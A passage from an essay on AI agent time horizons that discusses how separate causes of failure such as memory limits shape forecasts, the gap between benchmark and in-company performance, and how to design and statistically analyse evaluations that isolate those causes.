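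The 25% is an assumption, and estimates of the real share vary widely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* attributed 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures and 18% of GPT-5-mini's to memory limits. In the original version of the model, if a slowly shrinking cause accounted for 18% of failures, two-year growth would be 19-fold instead of 100-fold. Even a 2% share would reduce growth to 68-fold, because a cause that shrinks more slowly than the others makes up a growing share of the remaining failures.

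The model also assumes that each cause's failure rate stays constant throughout a run. Memory failures might become more likely as a run goes on, because there is more old text to confuse with the new. If the expected number of such failures rose with the square of the task's length, the horizon would grow only 2.5-fold in one year and 4-fold in two. The slowly improving cause also need not be memory. Poor judgement about which results matter would have the same effect if it improved as slowly.

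### How growth could speed up instead

A second cause of failure can also make growth faster than the trend if someone removes it. Suppose that after one year in the example, a better memory tool eliminates the slow cause. The horizon immediately rises 2.7-fold, and by the end of the second year it is 135 times its starting value, compared with 100 times under the simple extrapolation. Growth in the second year alone is 27-fold.

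The same tool would have raised the horizon by only a third if introduced at the start, when the slow cause accounted for a quarter of failures. Modest gains from memory tools today are therefore poor evidence that such tools will never matter much. Wu and colleagues' note-keeping model brought only small gains, but a similar tool could help more once other failures are rarer.

Step accuracy can have a similarly large effect. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 0.1% of its steps instead of 1% has a horizon ten times as long. It can reach that lower rate by repairing its mistakes instead of making fewer. If it makes mistakes in 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of them, its fatal rate is 0.1%. Raising the repair rate to 99% multiplies the horizon by ten again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of horizons mainly to greater reliability and better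 adaptation to mistakes, so these improvements have probably been lengthening horizons for some time.

AI could also speed up the research itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to research, and found no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

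If research on both causes went twice as fast, two years of progress in the example would take one, and the horizon would grow 14-fold in a year, faster than the tenfold trend despite the slow cause. But a general speed-up might not affect both causes equally. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

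### How steady the trend is

Estimates of a model's horizon are much less certain than estimates of how fast horizons grow. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the recorded human times are off by as much as people's times typically differ.

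The growth rate is steadier because an error that affects all tasks alike cancels out. If every recorded time is double the true time, every horizon is doubled too, but the ratio between this year's and last year's is still correct. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 in the horizon shifts a forecast by about four months. The effect of a 10% error in the doubling time starts small but grows. Over two years, horizons grow about 180-fold if they double every 3.2 months and 64-fold if they double every 4 months.

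An error that changes with task length would not cancel out. Such an error would arise if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than the people who did the easier tasks would have needed, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

Other choices also mostly affect the level. In a research note for METR, Barry found that reasonable alternatives to the usual curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing estimates by a factor of two in either direction. These figures come from the old suite, where the best models had reached the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, equivalent to about thirteen months of progress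 at the current pace. A slowdown would have to continue for some time before anyone could distinguish it from noise of that size.

So far, the forecasts that missed have been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year and added a little for possible faster growth. By March she considered the prediction much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A horizon of about a working week in November is at the top of her predicted range, though the comparison is rough because the task suite changed. If there is a slow second cause of failure, it hasn't yet dominated on METR's tasks.

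### The gap between benchmarks and companies' own work

In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend breaks down outside benchmarks. The evidence is data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, which OpenAI published in a post on research acceleration and Google in the documentation for its model Gemini 4 Argon. For benchmark performance, Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and converted each model's score into the implied METR horizon.

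At 80% success, the implied METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated the benchmark frontier on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. These ratios are larger than the first two, probably because they compare each company's data with the best model available anywhere, not with the same model.

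Naam's explanation is that real work is messy. A benchmark needs tasks that software can mark as passed or failed, which favours clear-cut problems, even within computer science. METR largely agrees. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, which would make a 33-fold gap unsurprising.

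One of the three objections in Naam's addendum is that the capabilities index may be a poor measure. Converting it to hours adds further error, and Nguyen and Fithian's curve illustrates that equal steps in ability need not mean equal multiples of human time. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other companies. That could explain some of the 133-fold gap, but not the 33-fold gap, which is a like-for-like comparison.

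The remaining objection is that some internal tasks may be impossible, for instance because the request rests on a mistake or the necessary data don't exist. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with β = 0.6, that shortens the 80% horizon by four fifths but the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% were impossible, the model wouldn't reach 80% success at any task length. A gap that is much smaller at 50% success than at 80% would therefore point to impossible tasks.

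Missing context could explain another part of the gap. METR's human times come from people who were new to the task, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. Someone who knows the project finishes the same work faster, so if the companies' figures reflect how long their own staff would take, the same task counts as shorter inside the company. If insiders were four times as fast, that and the fivefold effect of impossible tasks would together produce a 20-fold gap, even if the model performed as well as it did on the benchmark. Both numbers are made up, but neither is unreasonably large.

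The model may also lack what the insider knows, such as why the team abandoned an approach last month. It never had this information, though the resulting mistakes can look like forgetting. The human parallel would be a new colleague rather than someone with a small working memory, and the remedy would be better documentation.

A limit like working memory is a less likely explanation for most of the gap. An agent seldom builds up a long history of its own on a task that takes a person 12 minutes, though it may still have to find the relevant lines in a large codebase, where similar versions of the same file could interfere with one another. If keeping track of a long history were the main problem, models should do well on short internal tasks and fall behind only on long ones, but an 80% horizon of about ten minutes means that they already fail about a fifth of the time on tasks of that length.

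Models also fell short in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six of them on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee success on real work, though this result doesn't show whether memory, missing context or poor judgement caused the failures.

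Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts than its size. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The two-cause example would produce this pattern if benchmarks involved only the fast-shrinking cause and real work involved both. The benchmark horizon would grow 100-fold in two years and the real-work horizon 14-fold, so the gap would become seven times wider while METR's line stayed straight. But a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, especially if staff gave the models harder work as the models improved.

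If the gap stays at 33-fold and both horizons double every 3.6 months, the internal horizon lags the benchmark horizon by about a year and a half. If the internal horizon doubles only once a year, it will take about five years to reach today's benchmark horizon.

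## How to design evaluations that separate the causes

Forecasts based on time horizons depend on why agents fail, but the possible causes tend to increase together as tasks get longer. To separate them, researchers need a task in which they can vary one cause at a time.

Suppose an agent keeps the stock records of a warehouse. It starts with a list of products and quantities, then receives messages one at a time, such as "12 boxes of hinges arrived", and replies to each with the new quantity of that product. A program generates the messages, so every run can use new numbers. A step counts as correct, as in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, if the agent properly updated the quantity it last reported, even if that quantity was already wrong.

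### Changing one thing at a time

In the table, a memory limit means that the agent fails to find or use earlier information but can do the same step when given that information directly.

| What changes | Result that points to a memory limit | Result that points to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | Step accuracy falls during the run | Step accuracy stays constant, so errors only add up |
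| Difficulty of the arithmetic | Hard sums do more damage when there are many products to track | Hard sums do the same damage with few products or many |
| Number of products | Accuracy falls as products are added | Accuracy stays the same |
| Similarity of the products | Wrong replies match the quantity of a similar product | Wrong replies are slips in arithmetic |
| Errors in earlier replies | Right and wrong histories do equal harm | Wrong histories do more harm |
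| Access to notes | Notes of the current quantities help, and irrelevant notes don't | Neither kind helps, or both help equally |

Most of these changes also change something else unless the researcher prevents it. Adding messages makes the text longer, so the shorter runs need filler to match the length. If step accuracy still falls, the cause could be outdated quantities or the agent's own mistakes, which the later rows of the table help to distinguish. Adding products pushes the last mention of each one further back. The program can correct for this by comparing only steps where the product was last mentioned, say, ten messages ago.

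Harder arithmetic lowers accuracy whatever causes long-task failure, so an evaluation needs to compare the size of that drop when the agent tracks few products and when it tracks many. In Baddeley and Hitch's experiment, having to remember digits slowed volunteers most on the harder sentences. An agent with a similar limit would lose more accuracy from harder arithmetic when it has more products to track.

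For the fifth row, researchers plant mistakes in the agent's earlier replies, as Sinha and colleagues did. If the agent does worse after wrong replies than after correct ones, the difference is self-conditioning. An agent's past attempts could also help it. EBR-bench tests for this by having models play a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence so far that they learn from experience.

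Notes are harder to test fairly because writing them uses steps and tokens that could go to the task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with and without a notepad. On tasks that take people more than half an hour, the notepad never helped. Kimi K2.5's average score for partly completed work fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. But the agents had a fixed allowance of steps and tokens, and writing notes and rereading them at every step used some of it. The notes may have contained useful information but not helped enough to make up for this. A third condition, in which agents write notes that the software never shows them again, would measure how much writing alone lowers scores.

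Researchers also need to save the exact text the model received at each step, so they can check whether the scaffold had already removed the quantity the agent needed.

### A worked example

Suppose the warehouse agent gets 98% of steps right when researchers test each one separately, with the current quantity next to the message. A run has 50 steps and succeeds only if all of them are right. If step accuracy stayed the same throughout, the agent would succeed in

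0.98⁵⁰ = 36%

of its runs. It actually succeeds in 20 out of 100. In another 100 runs, the software repeats the current quantities before every message, and the agent succeeds in 35.

A success rate of 20% over 50 steps corresponds to a step accuracy of about 96.8%. The agent therefore errs on about 3.2% of steps in a normal run, compared with 2% in isolation, and the reminders remove nearly all of the excess. This suggests that the agent has trouble using earlier quantities. Fixing this would still leave about five eighths of its errors, because the agent gets 2% of steps wrong even in isolation.

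Self-conditioning can't explain the gap because it begins after the first mistake, when the run has already failed. If researchers judged only the final stock list, an agent could recover from a mistake, and self-conditioning would matter. The reminders would then have to repeat the quantities the agent last reported, because supplying the correct ones would repair its mistakes.

The reminders might also work by bringing the agent's attention back to the task. To check this, the software could repeat the original instructions instead of the quantities, at the same length and in the same place. If success rose to 35% again, the agent had probably lost track of its goal, not the stock.

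The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.062

so the difference of 15 percentage points is about 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 3 to 27 points. That is reasonable evidence that reminders help, but poor evidence of how much. If the true rates were 20% and 35%, an experiment of this size would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors only about two times in three. It would take about 180 runs per condition to raise that to nine in ten. A researcher who tests all six changes in the table also has six chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction raises the threshold to about 2.6 standard errors, which this result doesn't reach.

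The 36% prediction is uncertain because small errors in the estimate of step accuracy also compound. If the 98% came from 500 isolated steps, its 95% interval would run from about 96.8% to 99.2%, and the predicted success rate would range from 19% to 68%. The observed 20% would then be compatible with errors that only accumulate across steps. With 5,000 isolated steps, the predicted range narrows to between 30% and 44%. Comparing runs with and without reminders avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the prediction.

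The calculation also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, so each needs its own set of messages. Ten sets repeated ten times would contain much less information. Researchers can improve precision by using the same sets in both conditions and comparing the results set by set. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares conditions this way, using a paired test on the number of successes per task.

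### Applying the lessons of human testing

A single task would measure skill at keeping stock records as well as memory, so researchers could add tests in which the agent tracks where people are in a building, which files have changed, or which rules are in force. If the models that gain most from reminders on one test also gain most on the others, the tests have something in common beyond their content. Kearns similarly argues that many flawed benchmarks of one capability can together give a better estimate of it than any single benchmark. This works only if the flaws differ, so the tests shouldn't all use the same format.

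Hu and Lewis showed that models can fail the n-back because they misunderstand it. Evaluators can check for this here with a run of two or three messages in the same format, with only two products. They should leave out any model that can't do this reliably, or give it clearer instructions. Asking the model to state the old quantity before the new one also shows whether it used the wrong quantity or added wrongly.

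Before anyone correlates the gain from reminders with time horizons, they need to know how reliable it is. The gain is a difference between two scores, so it has the same weakness as scores on the Stroop task. Suppose models' true gains vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 100 runs per condition, each estimate has a standard error of 6.2 points, and the reliability of the gains is only

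5² / (5² + 6.2²) = 0.39

With 400 runs per condition, it rises to 0.72.

The steps also have to be equally difficult for each model. Suppose a memory problem adds a 1.2% risk of failure at every step for two models. Over 50 steps, a model with 99.9% step accuracy would drop from 95% success to 52%, while a model with 95% step accuracy would drop from about 8% to 4%. The first would appear to have a much worse memory, though the added risk is identical. Researchers could adjust the arithmetic for each model until all of them get the same share of sums right, as Conway and Engle did for people. They would need sums hard enough to challenge every model, unlike those in *WMIP*.

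### What to report besides one horizon

Reporting an 80% horizon alongside the 50% one shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons at much higher success rates are impractical to measure. It takes about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

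Repeated runs show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or fails unpredictably. A common measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has a pass^3 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^3 of 22%. Khanal and colleagues cite an example in which GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of customer-service tasks on one attempt and at 25% on all of eight. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts at only about 2% of tasks, so much of the failure must have been concentrated in particular tasks, as with GPT-5 on METR's suite.

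*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends counting an attempt as successful only if the agent also leaves stored data correct and causes no side effects. Otherwise, an agent that does its task but deletes an unrelated file would pass. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps its measures separate instead of merging them into one score, and recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs. This prevents researchers from choosing a standard after they see which one the agent meets.

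Survival by step is the share of runs without a fatal error up to that step. Researchers can estimate the hazard at each step by dividing the number of runs that fail there by the number still going. In the warehouse example, a constant hazard that leaves 20% of runs at step 50 would leave 45% at step 25. A hazard of 2% per step for the first 25 steps and 4.3% for the next 25 would also leave 20% at step 50, but it would leave 60% at step 25. Only the second pattern shows performance getting worse during a run. When tasks differ in difficulty, runs on the hard ones fail early and the remaining runs are on easier tasks, which can hide a rising hazard. Researchers therefore need to compare runs on tasks of similar difficulty. They should also record separately the runs that ended because the agent ran out of steps or money.

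Reports should also give results with the scaffold's memory (compaction, saved notes and any search of old records) switched on and off, with the same limit on how much work the model can do. If switching it off makes no difference on 50-step tasks but halves the success rate on 500-step tasks, success on the longer tasks depends heavily on the scaffold's memory.

### What current evaluations provide

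Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on general-assistant questions and simulated airline service. Their twelve measures of reliability covered whether an agent gets the same result each time, handles changed conditions, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Most models handled injected tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

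Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on the task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, so it needs a success rate beside it. It also depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance on every task would score 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three, so studies that use different numbers of runs can't compare their scores directly.

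Rabanser and colleagues' measures can show that an agent is unreliable, but they don't isolate the effect of memory, because no condition changes how much the agent has to remember. The study also shows the value of checking tasks for errors first. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Leaving those tasks out made the models appear better at judging their own success, because a wrong answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident.

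Khanal and colleagues vary task length directly, and their tasks show that work taking people the same amount of time can require very different numbers of steps. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people just as long. Scores for partly completed work fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

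They also conclude that success falls faster than it would if errors simply added up. Treating a long task as four short ones, they predict that Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, would succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones. It succeeded on 22%. But the same calculation underestimates the success rates of eight of the ten models. For Mistral Small 3.2, the predicted rate is 30% and the actual rate was 63%.Assuming that a long task equals four short ones is also rough, so these results can't show whether errors do more than add up. Testing that would require measuring accuracy on the individual steps of the long tasks.

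Another of their measures flags a "meltdown" when an agent's recent tool calls become too varied. At their threshold, five calls that use four or more different tools can count as a meltdown if they are more varied than the calls before them. An agent stuck repeating one call would never trigger the measure. Their finding that two of the best models melt down most often may therefore mean only that those models use a wider range of tools.

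Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, covers much longer work. An agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its code. It can run the original, read the documentation and see some of the tests, but its version must also pass hidden tests. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of that toolkit passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but still missed the benchmark's standard, which is a good reason to report partial results too.

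The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. By early July 2026 the best model scored 56%. Epoch AI now ranks models on 15 of the 25 programs, with three runs per task and a budget of 10 billion tokens and seven days for each attempt. Such a large budget makes an agent less likely to fail because it runs out of tokens.

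| Evaluation | Runs per task | Human time for the tasks | What researchers vary on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier suite | 6 | Seconds to about 30 hours | Nothing |
| Khanal and colleagues | 3 per condition | Under 5 minutes to over 2 hours | Access to a notepad |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 5 | Not reported | Wording, tool failures, data formats |
| MirrorCode | 3 | Up to months, by estimate | Programming language |

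In MirrorCode, agents rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and the less common Ada. This comes close to varying the difficulty of each step while keeping project size fixed. The benchmark doesn't isolate memory, though, because the scaffold uses compaction on long runs and an agent that forgets how the original program behaves can run it again. A high score shows that the whole system can finish a long project, but not how much of the project the model kept track of.

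### Cost, realism and whole systems

Long tasks are expensive to make and run. One of the METR paper's authors wrote, in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people and made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. Using only 32 of the 170 tasks would make those error bars about 2.3 times as wide. Running the worked example's 200 attempts on a MirrorCode task would cost about $50,000 at $251 each, or $520,000 at $2,600 each.

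Controlled tests are much cheaper. Khanal and colleagues estimate that their 23,392 runs cost between $80 and $120, and a test like the warehouse needs no human timings. Such a test can also stay useful for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, models reach the top of most benchmarks within months, but a program that generates tasks can always add more messages or products.

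The more serious objection is that results from the warehouse task may not predict performance on real work. A coding agent chooses which files to reread and what to write down, while the warehouse agent only answers messages. Even realistic benchmarks differ. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR staff member described MirrorCode as less representative of the tasks in METR's existing suite. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the reliability study, welcomed the open-ended tasks in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America. Open-ended tasks are closer to the work people want agents to do, but their steps are harder to count, match and score.

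To combine control with realism, researchers can stop an agent halfway through a real project and copy everything, including its files. Some copies continue with the full history, some with a summary, and some with only the files and the original instructions. All of them face the same remaining work, so differences in success come from the history. If a summary helps here and reminders help in the warehouse, the controlled test's results matter in practice. If reminders help only in the warehouse, developers shouldn't use those results to design agents. Epoch AI has released 22 of MirrorCode's programs along with its scaffold, so outside researchers could try this.

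Someone choosing a product needs only the result for the whole system, including its scaffold. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticised METR for not testing models inside coding products such as Claude Code, though according to a later correction to the post, METR did so with Claude Opus 4.5 and found no significant difference. A product's developers also need to know whether a better model or a better memory tool would fix the failures, so they have to run the product with its memory switched off as well.
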